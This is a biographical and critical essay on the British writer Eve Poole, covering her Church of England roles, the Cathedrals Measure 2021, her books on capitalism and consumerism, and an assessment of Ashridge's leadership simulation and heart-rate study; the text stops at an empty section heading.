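# Eve Poole: her career and writing, from the theology of capitalism to Robot Souls

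## Who is Eve Poole, and what posts has she held?

Eve Poole (born 1972) is a British writer on theology, capitalism and leadership. She taught at Ashridge Business School for about 15 years, held one of the most senior lay posts in the Church of England from 2018 to 2021, and became executive chair of the Woodard Corporation, a group of Anglican schools, in September 2024. None of these jobs was in computing, but people interested in AI know her for *Robot Souls* (2023), in which she argues that AI designers left out human traits, which she calls "junk code", that help keep people safe and cooperative.

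The book brought her a new audience. In 2024 she gave a talk on it at The AI Summit London, a large trade conference. The Scottish AI Summit's *Author of Robot Souls*, a speaker biography from the same year, lists her on a panel about how people describe the human. In *Robot Souls & Junk Code*, a November 2025 interview for his podcast Singularity.FM, Nikola Danaylov (2025) introduced her as a theologian and leadership scholar and asked how she got from the Church of England and an MBA to robots. In *Inspiring women in AI*, an undated interview, the academic publisher Taylor & Francis asked what had inspired her to take up AI, and she answered "Terror!" The International Society for Science and Religion also made her a Fellow for this work in May 2025.

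### Church, consultancy and business school

Poole went to school in St Andrews and, on an English-Speaking Union scholarship, in Connecticut. She then took a BA in theology at Durham University in 1993 and went to work for the Church Commissioners, the body that manages the Church of England's endowment of shares, land and other property and uses it to help fund bishops, cathedrals and parishes.

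The Commissioners also act somewhat like a tribunal, and Poole started in the department that does this work, the Pastoral and Redundant Churches Department. When a diocese wants to merge parishes or close a church, objectors have a legal right to put their case, and the Commissioners decide whether the scheme goes ahead. They also help decide whether a closed building is reused, preserved or demolished. It was an unusual first job for a theology graduate, and two decades later she returned to the same work at the top of the organisation.

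She left in 1997 and completed an MBA at the University of Edinburgh in 1998. She was the Association of MBAs' Student of the Year, according to *Eve Poole*, an author note from the bookseller AbeBooks. From 1998 to 2002 she worked at the consultancy Deloitte as a specialist in change management, which means helping an organisation and its staff through a restructuring or a new way of working. Her clients were in the capital markets and the public sector.

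In 2002 she joined Ashridge, a business school in Hertfordshire that mainly teaches working managers. She taught leadership, served as deputy director of the school's Public Leadership Centre, and kept a link with Ashridge after Hult International Business School took it over in 2014. While on the faculty she also wrote a Cambridge doctorate on the Church of England's views of capitalism, completed in 2010. The Evangelical Alliance's short profile *Eve Poole* (2011) divides her working life up to then into three careers, as a church administrator, consultant and teacher.

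That count leaves out the Scottish Redundant Churches Trust, a charity that looks after historic Scottish churches that no longer have a congregation. Poole ran it at some point before 2018. The Church of England mentioned the job, without dates, when it announced her return to the Commissioners that year. Her first post also dealt with what to do with churches that had lost their congregations.

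She also sat on the boards of several small Christian organisations concerned with work and management. She was a trustee and deputy chair of the Christian Association of Business Executives (2005 to 2011), a trustee of the Foundation for Church Leadership (2006 to 2012) and a founding director of the Foundation for Workplace Spirituality (2007 to 2014). At other times she served on the management boards of Theos, a think tank on religion and society, and of Faith in Business, a project at the Cambridge theological college Ridley Hall. None of these was a large job, but together they involved her in English Christians' debates about business during the years she was writing about it.

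In June 2015, Poole became the first woman to chair the governors of Gordonstoun, a boarding school in Moray in the north of Scotland whose former pupils include Prince Philip and King Charles. She held the post until 2021. Her predecessor, Bryan Williams, had been chairman for 11 years and a governor for 21. The chair leads the board that oversees the school, while the head, at the time Simon Reid, runs it day to day.

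The school's announcement, which UK Boarding Schools carried, shows how Poole had begun to use her experience from one job in another. She was by then associate faculty at Ashridge, and lectured at Edinburgh University and, as a visitor, at the Bath and Surrey business schools. Reid welcomed her experience in business and her "deep rooted moral values". Poole said her work with companies had taught her that "it is character more than anything else that wins through", and she wanted Gordonstoun to go on setting the agenda for schools that try to form character as well as teach academic subjects. These are statements of intent made at the time of the appointment, and are little evidence of what the board did over the next six years.

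### Third Church Estates Commissioner

Poole became Third Church Estates Commissioner in April 2018, succeeding Andrew Mackie, who had served since January 2013. Church Times' *Dr Eve Poole to be the next Third Church Estates Commissioner* (2018) reported the appointment on 6 March. Three Church Estates Commissioners head the Church Commissioners. The First leads on investments. The Second, a member of Parliament, answers questions about the Church in the House of Commons. The Third chairs the committees on bishoprics, cathedrals, parish reorganisation and church property. In 2018 the other two commissioners were Loretta Minghella and Dame Caroline Spelman MP.

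The Archbishop of Canterbury, Justin Welby, welcomed her "significant leadership and management experience". Minghella spoke of an "expanded role". Poole said that it was a time of change for the Church, "and for the cathedrals in particular", and cathedrals became the main business of her term. When she left, the Church of England's *Church Commissioners recognises Eve Poole’s successes as Third Church Estates Commissioner* said her appointment had been "specifically focussed" on bringing in new cathedral legislation.

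While she was Commissioner, Poole was a member of the General Synod, the national assembly of the established Church of England. The Synod debates public questions and passes church legislation, and its bishops, clergy and lay people sit in three separate houses. Its laws, called Measures, have the same force as Acts of Parliament once Parliament has approved them.

A change to how cathedrals work starts as a draft Measure, which the Synod debates in general terms. A revision committee then goes through it clause by clause, and the draft returns to the full Synod for amendment and a final vote, which normally requires a majority in each of the three houses. After that, a committee of MPs and peers examines the Measure and reports on it. The Commons and the Lords can accept or reject it but cannot amend it, so the text has to be right before it reaches Parliament. Royal Assent is the last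 step.

The case for changing cathedral law arose after Peterborough Cathedral fell into serious financial difficulty in 2016. An English cathedral is a legally independent body with its own clergy, staff and budget, and the bishop whose seat it houses does not run it. The Bishop of Peterborough carried out a visitation, a formal inspection, and in January 2017 asked for a review of whether the existing law was adequate. That spring, the Archbishops of Canterbury and York set up the Cathedrals Working Group to look at how cathedrals govern themselves, manage their money and answer for both.

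The Cathedrals Measure 2021 was the result. Under the old law, the dean and the residentiary canons, the senior clergy who run a cathedral, could hold most of the seats on its governing body, the Chapter, and so in effect supervise themselves. The new Measure keeps the dean as chair but gives most seats to non-executive members, who have no management job in the cathedral and are better placed to ask awkward questions about the accounts. It also requires each Chapter to have a finance committee and an audit and risk committee.

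The Measure's larger break with the past was to bring cathedrals for the first time under the Charity Commission, the state regulator for charities in England and Wales. Charity law had long treated them as a special case, largely outside the Commission's reach. A cathedral now has to meet the same standards of reporting and trusteeship as a hospice or a museum, and a body outside the Church can step in when something goes wrong. Cathedrals also have more administration, because the Church Commissioners kept their supervisory role and there are now two regulators to satisfy. That is probably a modest burden for a large foundation with professional staff. It will be harder on small cathedrals with tight budgets, which were part of the reason for the reform.

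The Synod gave the Measure its final approval in November 2020, and Royal Assent followed in April 2021. The Church of England's farewell notice said that Poole had "successfully led" the Measure's introduction, but the Working Group, the Synod's revision committee and the Church's lawyers also helped to write it. It is still reasonable to call the Measure the main achievement of her term, because she took the job to see it through and it became law before she left.

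Poole inherited the Mission and Pastoral Committee, which handled parish reorganisation, and the Church Buildings (Uses and Disposals) Committee, which handled closed churches. Early in her term she merged them into a single Mission, Pastoral and Church Property Committee. The merger seems sensible, since a plan to combine parishes often leaves a church building unneeded, and the same people can now consider both questions.

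She also chaired the Bishoprics and Cathedrals Committee, through which she secured £20 million for the Cathedrals Sustainability Fund over the Commissioners' three-year spending period. The fund gave cathedrals emergency support after the Covid-19 lockdown cut off their income from visitors, events and shops. She secured the money during a reform meant to make cathedrals manage their finances better. When she left, David Walker, the Bishop of Manchester, said she had worked "well beyond her areas of primary responsibility".

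Accounts differ on when Poole left office. Some biographical listings give 2022, but the evidence from the Church points to 2021. In her leaving statement, she said that the Cathedrals Measure was in place and that a review of the Mission and Pastoral Measure, the law on parish reorganisation and church closures, was under way "following the July Synod". She had started in April 2018, and the Church described her term as three years, so this must have been the Synod of July 2021. Sarum College, a Christian study centre in Salisbury where she is a visiting scholar, also gives her dates as 2018 to 2021. The more detailed accounts date her departure to October 2021, after about three and a half years in office. She said the next big project was a good point to make way for someone new, and the Church said she was going back to teaching and writing. Flora Winfield succeeded her.

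### Since 2021

Poole published *Robot Souls* within two years of returning to writing, but she also went back to running organisations. In 2022 she was interim chief executive of the Royal Society of Edinburgh, Scotland's national academy, which elects scholars as fellows and advises on public questions. In 2023 and 2024 she held the same post at the Carnegie Trust for the Universities of Scotland, founded by the industrialist Andrew Carnegie in 1901 to fund students and research. An interim chief executive runs an organisation until a permanent one takes over. Poole's background in change management made her an obvious choice for this work, though interim chief executives seldom have a lasting effect.

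Poole received an OBE, a British state honour, at New Year 2023 for her work in education and on gender equality. In January 2024 she became Canon Prebendary of Newthorpe at York Minster, an old title attached to one of the seats in the cathedral. She is a lay canon, meaning she is not ordained, and she sits on the Minster's Chapter, the kind of governing body that her Measure reshaped.

Her main post is now at the Woodard Corporation, a group of independent and state schools that goes back to Nathaniel Woodard, a Victorian priest who founded Anglican boarding schools. Its schools include Ardingly College and Hurstpierpoint College in Sussex. The Charity Commission's *Trustees THE WOODARD CORPORATION* listed Richard Morse as chair in the spring of 2024, and Poole took over that September as executive chair. An executive chair normally helps to manage the organisation as well as leading its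 board. The Independent Schools Yearbook's *WOODARD SCHOOLS* gives her the same title.

She still held the post in June 2026, according to Woodard Schools' *Woodard Trustees*. The same list describes Sally Pelham, a solicitor, as chair of the Board of Trustees, but Woodard Schools do not explain how she and Poole divide the work. Perhaps Pelham runs the board's meetings and Poole the executive side.

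Poole has kept several lighter commitments alongside this job. Besides her place at Sarum College, where her subject is human flourishing, she is a visiting fellow of the Leadership Lab at Hult, the school that absorbed Ashridge. She is also a trustee of the Edinburgh Sacred Arts Festival and belongs to the group that advises the Scottish Episcopal Church on ethical investment. She does not appear to be a trustee of the Woolf Institute, a Cambridge charity that studies relations between Jews, Christians and Muslims. In April 2026, the 13 names in the Charity Commission's *Trustees WOOLF INSTITUTE* did not include hers. The register covers only trustees, so she could still have a staff or advisory role there.

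## What did she argue about the Church, capitalism and consumerism?

Poole published three books on the economy between 2010 and 2018. She wrote the first for theologians and church leaders, the second for the general public and the third for Christians who worry about how they spend money. In all three she argues that market economics depends on a poor account of what people are like, and that Christian theology has a better one.

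### The Church on Capitalism

Palgrave Macmillan published Poole's *The Church on Capitalism* in 2010, two years into the recession. She based the book on the thesis for her part-time Cambridge doctorate, which covers what the Church said about capitalism between 1989 and 2008. Its introduction opens in November 1989, when the General Synod was sitting in London while the cellist Rostropovich played Bach in the rubble of the Berlin Wall. She writes that capitalism went largely unchallenged from then until the credit markets failed in 2007 and 2008. She wanted to know what the Church of England had said about capitalism in those years, and how good its theology was.

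Poole began with the Synod's debates. In *General Synod Views*, the first chapter, she used "capitalism" as the Synod did, to mean the economic arrangements people live under, rather than as a pure concept, because no pure form exists outside textbooks. Arguments about these arrangements are usually over how much the state should own and how much private owners should. The Synod's debates were mostly about ethical investment, international debt, fair trade, state support for industries and sustainable development. Stuart Weir, in his review *The Church on Capitalism*, highlights her finding that Synod members preferred government regulation and did not trust business to behave well without it. Poole suspected that this preference was partly habit, since the Synod makes laws itself and so tends to recommend them.

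Her second chapter, *Church of England Commentators*, covers individual Anglicans who wrote specifically about capitalism in the period. Their views differed widely. Bishop Richard Harries thought the Churches should call the system wholesome in principle, because people otherwise have little reason to act with integrity inside it. The theologian Ronald Preston said that capitalism takes for granted a moral foundation that it tends to undermine. Brian Griffiths ran Margaret Thatcher's Policy Unit and gave her a biblical case for her reforms. Poole left him out because his two main books came out in 1982 and 1984, but she refers to him where his influence shows.

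To judge all this material she needed a standard, and she built one from typologies, the schemes theologians use to sort theology into kinds. H. Richard Niebuhr, for example, classified the ways Christians have related to the culture around them. Poole compared eight such thinkers, including George Lindbeck and Rowan Williams, and separated theology that serves a particular worldview from theology more concerned with method, which she calls "etiquette". The comparison gave her six criteria. She asks how a given theology

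1. deals with "shared and asymmetric belief contexts", roughly, audiences that do or do not hold the speaker's beliefs;
2. articulates a worldview;
3. attends to methodological etiquette, or the proper way to conduct the argument;
4. attends to Christian doctrine;
5. attends to Christian praxis, meaning what Christians do;
6. "flexes mood" to suit its purpose and audience.

The last of these comes from grammar, and Poole returned to it in a chapter for Kidwell and Doherty's collection *Theology and Economics* (2015). According to Kent Seibert's review of the book, she advised theologians to switch from the realis mood, which states what is the case, to the irrealis, which covers what might be or ought to be. Bankers will probably stop listening to a theologian who tells them usury is a sin, but they might discuss what lending would look like if it had to leave the borrower better off.

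In the fourth chapter, *Critique of Church of England Views*, Poole judges the Synod and then the commentators against the six criteria. *The Implications of the Financial Crisis and the Recession*, a Synod paper from just after the period she covers, illustrates the first criterion. Malcolm Brown, the Church's director of mission and public affairs, wrote it in January 2009 for the Synod's February meeting. He pointed out that Keynesian economics, in which governments steer capital towards useful ends, needs a public that broadly agrees on those ends. The free-market economists of the Chicago School had answered that modern society is a "society of strangers" with no such agreement, and that the anonymous market suits strangers well. Brown then asked whether the nation still shares a common ethic, and whether the communal assumptions of the gospel fit a society of separate individuals. He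 does well here by Poole's first criterion because he does not assume that his audience shares his beliefs.

Poole describes how the Church Commissioners quickly sold their shares in the broadcaster BSkyB over its "adult content", which they called a simple moral issue. They did not think armaments or breast-milk substitutes were so simple. Poole found the inconsistency "curious", and noticed that the Commissioners were readier to take an ethical stand when it would not upset the portfolio. She saw the same pattern in the Synod, which discussed personal morality in theological terms but corporate conduct in secular political ones, and so used the least theology on questions about capitalism, where it was most needed.

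In her *Conclusion*, Poole argued that the Church should strengthen its theology before it joins the economic debate, particularly its ecclesiology (its account of what the church is) and its anthropology (its account of human nature). Without a clear view of human nature, the Church has little to set against the economist's view, and if it cannot explain what a church is for, it will sound like another pressure group. She also wanted the Church to make more active use of its position in society.

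Weir thought Poole had delivered what she promised, though his review appeared in the journal of Faith in Business, a project on whose board she has served. His main objection concerns the second criterion. Poole says that a Christian worldview should include the "orders of creation", the idea that God instituted family, economy and government. Weir replies that it also needs the new creation, the future Christians believe God intends for the world, since without it the Church has no goal to guide it. His objection is fair, because the orders of creation support the view that markets have a proper place but give little help in deciding what sort of economy to work towards. Weir also wanted more detailed work on the Bible and found the synthesis of so many thinkers unclear in places.

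Brown, who wrote the official response to Poole's chapter in the 2015 collection *Theology and Economics*, was cool towards the framework. Justin Lillard, in another review of the collection, reports that Brown thought her application of it left much to be desired. Peter Sedgwick (2012) reviewed Poole's earlier book in *Studies in Christian Ethics* together with Jean Lee's *The Two Pillars of the Market*, which was also written to get theologians and economists talking.

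The most hostile reading came from the theologian Marika Rose (2016), in *It's Not the Money but the Love of Money*. Rose draws on the philosopher Maurizio Lazzarato, who argues that an economy built on debt needs people with consciences, because they feel bound to repay. On this view, a Church that works to make individuals more virtuous helps keep capitalism going. Most of Rose's evidence concerns Anglicans whom Poole was describing, and Poole herself had complained about the Synod's focus on personal morality. But Rose also quotes one of Poole's own remedies, to "educate and prime the moral compass" so that advertisers cannot easily sway it. The objection does apply to this remedy, and Poole later built much of *Buying God* around it.

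### Capitalism's Toxic Assumptions

In *Capitalism's Toxic Assumptions* (2015) Poole set out her own case against the market as it now works. She told the Anglican blog Psephizo, in an interview during the Covid-19 pandemic, that she had left the Christian basis of the argument implicit so as to reach the widest possible audience. Her "toxic assumptions" are seven ideas that she thinks served the world well in the past and now do harm:

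1. Competition: firms do best by trying to beat one another.
2. The invisible hand: people trading in their own interest produce a good result for everyone, so governments can stand back.
3. Utility: people choose rationally whatever benefits them most.
4. Agency theory: managers and staff follow their own interests unless the owners find ways to keep them in line.
5. Pricing: the market price is the fair price.
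6. Shareholder value: a company should be run for its shareholders.
7. Limited liability: investors in a company that fails should lose only what they put in.

The first one she identified was agency theory. Poole told Psephizo that it was "an outrage" to build a system of employment on the idea that people have to be forced into line, and that only a very medieval view of original sin could justify it. Her objection supplies some of the anthropology she had found missing in the Synod. One reader of the interview replied that the Book of Proverbs is at least as harsh about human obstinacy. An economist could add that agency theory assumes only that a manager and an owner want somewhat different things and that the owner cannot watch everything the manager does. Her practical point is stronger. Madan Sabnavis (2015), reviewing *Capitalism's Toxic Assumptions*, reports her argument that share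 options, which firms use to align managers' interests with owners', divide those managers from their lower-paid colleagues.

Shine points out in *'Toxic Assumptions' makes good points, marred by untested claims* that some of the other objections are familiar. Economists had doubted the invisible hand and the rational consumer for decades. Poole does have some good examples, though. Poor countries have to open their markets to the West while Western governments protect their own farmers with subsidies. Diamonds sell for very little second-hand, which makes it hard to believe that the shop price reflects lasting value.

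Shine's reviewer preferred the chapters on shareholders and limited liability. Managers justify their decisions by appealing to the shareholder, whom Poole caricatures as a "loyal, tweed-suited old man" who put his savings into the firm when it needed him. She says the real shareholder is usually a computer or a fund manager watching a spreadsheet. Poole said in a January 2015 talk at the London School of Economics that the average share is held for 11 seconds, as Pressiana Naydenova (2015) reported in *Reforming the religion of Economics*. That average is probably dominated by high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell the same shares many times a day. The figure is a poor guide to who owns a company, because pension funds and index funds often hold shares for years.

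Limited liability makes the problem worse, in Poole's view. An investor who puts in £100 can lose at most £100 but can gain far more, so they have reason to favour risky strategies. An economist would accept this but reply that few people would put savings into firms run by strangers if they could also lose their houses. Poole objects partly to the lack of alternatives, as she says 98% of British companies use this model.

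#### The case against competition

The chapter on competition caused the most argument. The usual view is that competition makes sellers cut their prices and improve their goods. Poole objects that people who hold this view treat business as a zero-sum game, in which one side can win only what the other loses. She argues that this does not describe most companies, which cannot risk ruining their reputation to beat a rival once and need a strong industry around them to keep their suppliers in business.

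She bases this on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms have an agreement. If both keep it, they earn 3 each, and if both break it, 1 each. If only one breaks it, that firm earns 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, breaking the agreement earns a firm more whatever the other does, so both break it and end up with 1 each.

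Cooperation can be the better choice if the firms expect to meet again. Suppose a firm that has been cheated never cooperates afterwards. The cheat then gains 2 in the first round (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later one (1 instead of 3). Keeping the agreement is therefore the better choice if there is always more than an even chance of another round. The CFA Institute (2012), a professional body for investment managers, credits a 1981 paper by Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton with starting this line of research, and concludes that capitalism needs both competition and cooperation. Rinchen Norbu (2015), in *Capitalism and its need for reform*, instead connects Poole's argument with the equilibrium named after John Nash. This is a mistake, because her argument depends on the game being repeated, and in the Nash equilibrium of a single round both firms cheat.

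Poole's alternative is "co-opetition", a mixture of competition and cooperation that she compares to professional sport, where clubs try to beat each other but all need the league. Sabnavis lists some of her examples of businesses working together, including airline loyalty schemes, clearing houses and OPEC, the oil producers' cartel.

OPEC is an awkward example, since its members cooperate by restricting the supply of oil, which makes their customers pay more. An economist could say that the prisoner's dilemma leaves out the customers, who pay for the firms' extra earnings when two firms keep an agreement to hold prices up. For this reason, competition authorities want cartel members to cheat on each other, and often offer leniency to the first one to confess. Shine's reviewer points out that businesses have often worked together to fix prices and keep out smaller rivals. One of Psephizo's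 readers added that economists regard monopoly as worse than zero-sum. A monopolist's high price drives away some buyers who would have paid what the goods cost to make, and nobody benefits from those lost sales.

Poole therefore has good reason to recommend cooperation with suppliers, or between banks that share a clearing house. The same reasoning does not justify price agreements between rivals, and co-opetition is of little use as a policy without a rule for distinguishing these agreements from legitimate cooperation.

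She also argues that the zero-sum view has lasted so long because men have dominated industry, government and universities. Under stress, she says, men tend towards "fight or flight" and see any threat as a contest, while women "tend and befriend", drawing other people closer. She concludes that for decisions under pressure, "your best bet is to put women in charge", unless the situation really is win or lose. Sabnavis liked this argument and repeated her suggestion that the financial crisis would have ended sooner if boardrooms had responded in the female way. Among the reviewers who disliked it, Naydenova called the link with gender "somewhat reductive", Norbu called it "slightly bizarre", and Shine's reviewer had met plenty of female executives as aggressive as the men.

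The critics have the stronger case. Even if men and women differ on average in how they react to stress, companies do not choose their directors at random, so the averages are weak evidence about the people who reach the board. The argument from game theory does not depend on the claim anyway, since the men who ran the great cartels were very good at cooperating.

#### Voting with money

Poole also looked to consumers for change. In *Rebooting capitalism*, a talk at the think tank Theos in November 2017, she described the market as a mass of messages about supply and demand. She said the rich world shapes it because it has more "votes", and that people who want change can start by using theirs more carefully. She had asked her audience at the London School of Economics to think about where they banked and shopped, whether they gave to charity and whether they paid in cash, which she said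 could help struggling businesses. She told Psephizo that customers had done more for fair trade, and to get rid of plastic straws, than "slow and clunky regulation" could. Poole had found the Synod too fond of regulation, but she seems rather too dismissive of it here. Straws are a mixed example, because England banned their supply in October 2020.

Maurizio, a reader of Naydenova's report, asked why Poole called individuals' decisions bad and then left reform to the same individuals, when their decisions already set prices. He also asked who decides what counts as ethical. Poole answered that she was worried about a prior question, "whose market?" She said the strong had colonised the market, and she wanted to let more of the world's people take part. She admitted that this left his question about ethics open. Her answer also shows the limits of her remedy, since people with very little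 money can hardly vote with their spending.

Poole has never wanted to abolish capitalism. She told Psephizo that "it isn't terminally ill, it's just got a virus", and that it was the best hope for dealing with global inequality if people could fix the bugs in time. The publicity for her Greenbelt festival talk on capitalism's toxic assumptions calls them "design assumptions", and she made a similar complaint about AI in *Robot Souls*.

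### Buying God

In *Buying God* (2018), Poole made the Christian argument openly. The first half, on how to do theology, returns to the worldview and etiquette types of her thesis. The second half is about consumerism, which she calls the "software" that runs on the "hardware" of capitalism.

That August, she summarised her account of consumerism in a Church Times article, *How to loosen the grip of consumerism*. One of her examples is the Poonicorn, a £5 keyring in the shape of a poo emoji with a unicorn's horn, which hatches from an egg. Children want to collect the whole set. Poole thinks adults behave in much the same way, and that the cause is yearning, which is not bad in itself. She follows St Augustine, who wrote that human hearts are restless until they rest in God. Advertisers, who used to show people a product, have learned to profit from this restlessness by showing them who they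 could become if they bought it. The purchase cannot satisfy them for long, because they were looking for an identity, and soon there is something newer to buy.

Poole accepts that the yearning will not go away and proposes directing it towards God. She argues that people who believe they are already loved can ask what they expect a purchase to do for them and whether it ever could. In the book she recommends building character, virtue and habit, and provides a "consumption audit" to help readers examine their lives and spending, a month of exercises in virtue, a consumer's prayer and a six-week reflection course.

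Mark Clavier (2018) reviewed *Buying God* for the Church Times when he was a canon at Brecon Cathedral and about to publish his own book on consumer culture. He found Poole's account of capitalism convincing and welcomed the practical material, which he could imagine small groups using. He was less happy that the style moves between chatty and highly technical, because she reused earlier writing, and that she surveys many theologians without engaging closely with a few. His main criticism was that the book barely discusses the Church as a community with a history. This seems to leave Christians with little but their own willpower to resist consumer culture, so the audit looks "rather futile" against relentless marketing. He thought she should have paid more attention to the Church as an economy.

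Poole's own diagnosis strengthens this criticism. If advertisers work on desires that people barely notice, an occasional review of one's spending is a weak defence against messages that arrive on a phone all day. A community can do more, because its members can share what they own, lend to each other and make it normal to want less. A church with land and investments can also decide how to use them. Poole knew this side of the Church well, as she had just become one of the Church Commissioners' senior officers when the book came out. She had also said in 2010 that the Church's theology of itself was too weak for the economic debate, and Clavier found much the same weakness in her own work. The book's six-week course partly answers his objection if people take it together, but she put it at the back, among the resources.

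## How did she teach leadership at Ashridge?

From 2002 Poole taught at Ashridge on open programmes, which any manager could book, and on custom programmes for single employers. She taught leadership, learning, emotional intelligence and ethics, according to her publisher's author note. Her students came from companies, public bodies and charities, and she was also deputy director of the Public Leadership Centre.

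Catherine Francis, who interviewed Poole for *Woman Alive* in 2016, named Tesco, WH Smith and Lufthansa among her clients. For another client, the Royal Shakespeare Company, Poole helped some of its members think about power and politics for a production of *Measure for Measure*, and went to the first night to see the result. She found little appetite for ethics in the business world, although her lectures on it were often the ones that affected people most. She also got used to lecturing to rooms of older men who assumed she was wrong if they disagreed with her. She set up Verve, which offered courses and coaching to women building a career or returning to one. She and Carla Millar edited the essay collection *Ethical Leadership* (2011).

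By 2014 Poole was an associate of Ashridge. Later, under Hult, she was adjunct faculty in leadership, according to the AbeBooks author note. Adjuncts usually teach without a permanent post. She also joined Hult's global advisory council.

The course most closely connected with her is The Leadership Experience, a simulation in which managers practise the hardest moments of a senior job before taking one. Her publisher calls her its "architect", but she did not build it alone. Melissa Carr co-wrote an early paper about it with her, and Megan Reitz taught on it and did much of the later research.

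### Critical incidents

The course began with a research project in 2003, when Ashridge wanted to improve its leadership programmes. Researchers asked board-level leaders what they wished they had known ten years earlier. Mark Pegg recalled the answers in the Chartered Management Institute's *The big learning moments of my career* (2019). Most of the leaders wished they had learned more about themselves, and many said they had learned most from major events in their careers, good and bad, which the researchers called "critical incidents".

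They also asked which incidents had shaped people most as leaders. Hundreds of senior leaders answered the two questions over the next decade, according to Ashridge's 2017 blog post *What do you wish you'd known 10 years ago?* One leader suddenly had to run a department and find the courage to do it. Another lost all respect for a boss who took the credit for their work.

Poole's book *Leadersmithing* (2017) has 17 critical incidents, which Mary Kamau lists in George Fox University's *Leadership Development can be a predictable Process of apprenticeship* (2021). Some are about taking charge: stepping up to a bigger job, making key decisions, taking a risk, facing an important board meeting and admitting a mistake. Others are about staff: tackling poor performance, delegating, motivating people, listening to them, exchanging feedback and adapting one's style. The remaining six are coping with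 change, managing ambiguity, "doing the maths", "joining the dots", knowing when to ask for help and balancing work with the rest of life. Several of these are habits, such as work-life balance, that a course can't stage in an afternoon the way it can stage a board meeting.

The method of choosing the incidents has two weaknesses. The researchers asked people who had reached the top, so they did not hear from managers who went through the same crises and never recovered. They also relied on memory, and Ashridge's own theory is that people remember emotional events best. If so, leaders would probably name dramatic events even if they had learned more from years of ordinary work. The list is still a sensible guide to what senior managers find hard, but it is weaker evidence of how they learned to handle it.

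### Rehearsing under pressure

Poole and Carr (2006), in *What I wish I'd known 10 years ago*, described the course under an earlier name, the Future Leaders Experience. They wanted to give future leaders "muscle memory in lieu of 20/20 foresight". Participants spent two or three days running an imaginary company of the future and dealing with critical incidents, such as having a difficult conversation with an actor or answering questions live on camera. Some took part while others watched, and afterwards they reflected on what had happened and got feedback.

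Poole and her colleagues used a theory from psychology to explain why the pressure was valuable. People facing a stressful situation judge almost at once whether they can cope with it. If they think they can, they go into a "challenge" state and think clearly; if not, they go into a "threat" state and think badly. In a column for a human resources forum, Poole (2014) emphasised that being "resourced to cope" is a feeling and not a scientific measure, so training can change it. Her example was practising difficult conversations until they are no longer frightening. The emotion of a rehearsal should therefore make the lesson easier to remember, and the memory should make the next crisis feel more manageable.

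The Ashridge team used "muscle memory", which normally means a physical skill such as riding a bicycle, as a metaphor. The metaphor is slightly awkward for a short course, because cyclists learn by repetition and a manager in the simulation may get only one attempt at each incident.

Poole's account of stress also changed with her subject. In the column she wrote that people think best in "fight" mode and should learn where theirs begins. A year later, in *Capitalism's Toxic Assumptions*, she gave men's tendency to "fight or flight" as a reason to put women in charge under pressure. Both claims could be true if the fight response sharpens thinking but makes people too competitive, though it would then be riskier for a leader than the column suggests.

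### The heart-rate study

Ashridge had anecdotal evidence that the course worked and wanted to know why. Poole, Lee Waller, Reitz and Angela Muir worked with Patricia Riddell, a neuroscientist at the University of Reading, to measure how participants' bodies responded during the simulation. Ashridge published a report in 2014, and Waller, Reitz and colleagues followed it with a journal article, *Experiential learning as preparation for leadership* (2017).

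The researchers studied 28 people, 19 men and 9 women aged 26 to 55, on two identical two-day courses set up for the research. Some were Ashridge MBA students and the rest worked for its clients. Everyone wore a heart monitor day and night. The researchers took each person's average heart rate over ten minutes at 4.30 in the morning and subtracted it from the highest rate, averaged over 30 seconds, during each of three activities. Two were critical incidents, the difficult conversation and the questions on camera. The third was a physical group activity, meant to be enjoyable, which they expected to raise heart rates but not to be connected with learning.

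The researchers measured learning with a questionnaire of 28 statements, such as "I feel more confident about tackling difficult conversations". Participants said how far they agreed at the end of the course and again a month later. The researchers sorted the answers into four scales: self as leader, adapting to others, difficult situations, and a general scale called learning and development. They then calculated the correlation between the rise in participants' heart rates and the learning they reported. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

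The general scale produced the most consistent results:

| Activity | Average peak heart rate (beats per minute) | Correlation with learning and development, at the end | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversation | 81 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Questions on camera | 92 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Group activity | 95 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

At the end of the course, heart rate in both critical incidents also correlated with the self as leader scale, and heart rate in the difficult conversation correlated with the difficult situations scale. A month later, only the general scale was still significantly related to heart rate. Of the 24 correlations across all the activities, scales and dates, 9 were significant. Chance alone would produce about one, so it probably doesn't explain them all.

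The estimates are very imprecise, however. For the difficult conversation, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation in the table runs from 0.11 (almost nothing) to 0.74 (strong). The statistics for the main comparison of heart rates also imply that only 22 of the 28 people had complete recordings. *The Neuroscience of Leadership Development*, the 2014 report by Waller, Reitz and colleagues, overstated the results by treating a correlation of 0.56 as if heart rate explained 56% of the differences in learning. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 31%.

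The group activity is a bigger problem for Poole's theory. If people learn because they rehearse hard moments under stress, a cheerful physical game should not work as well. But the correlations between heart rate and learning were at least as high for the game as for the critical incidents, and Waller and colleagues found no significant differences between them. They suggested that people with an "approach" personality, who are keen to pursue rewards, had been more engaged in the game and so more open to learning from it. But in their own analysis, personality did not account for the link between heart rate and learning.

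A simpler explanation is that enthusiastic people put more effort into everything and then rated the course generously. This would produce a correlation for all three activities even if nobody had learned anything from the stress. To rule it out, the researchers would have needed a second group that learned the same skills without the pressure.

It is also unclear how stressed people were. Heart rates in the difficult conversation peaked at 81 on average, well above the sleeping average of 60 but ordinary for someone who is awake and talking. That average seems to include people who were only watching, and individual increases ranged from zero to 92 beats. Heart rate is also a poor way to distinguish challenge from threat, since it can rise in both. The researchers did find that the relationship held for people who only watched the conversation, which is useful for a business school because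 hiring enough actors for everyone to have a turn is expensive.

The study measured how much people felt they had learned, at the time and a month later, so it does not show that anyone led better afterwards. Waller and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended that future researchers ask participants' managers, colleagues and staff. They had not checked whether people felt better able to cope after the course, or whether they handled later crises better.

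Ashridge and Poole were less careful when they wrote for the public. In its 2017 blog post, Ashridge told potential customers that neuroscience had "proven" that the muscle memory would help them back at work. Poole wrote in her column that people who got a bit stressed were the most likely to be "learning their socks off". In the same piece she rejected "happy sheets", the forms on which participants rate a course as they leave. The study's questionnaire was more detailed but had much the same weakness, because it relied on participants' own judgement of their progress.

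### Leadersmithing

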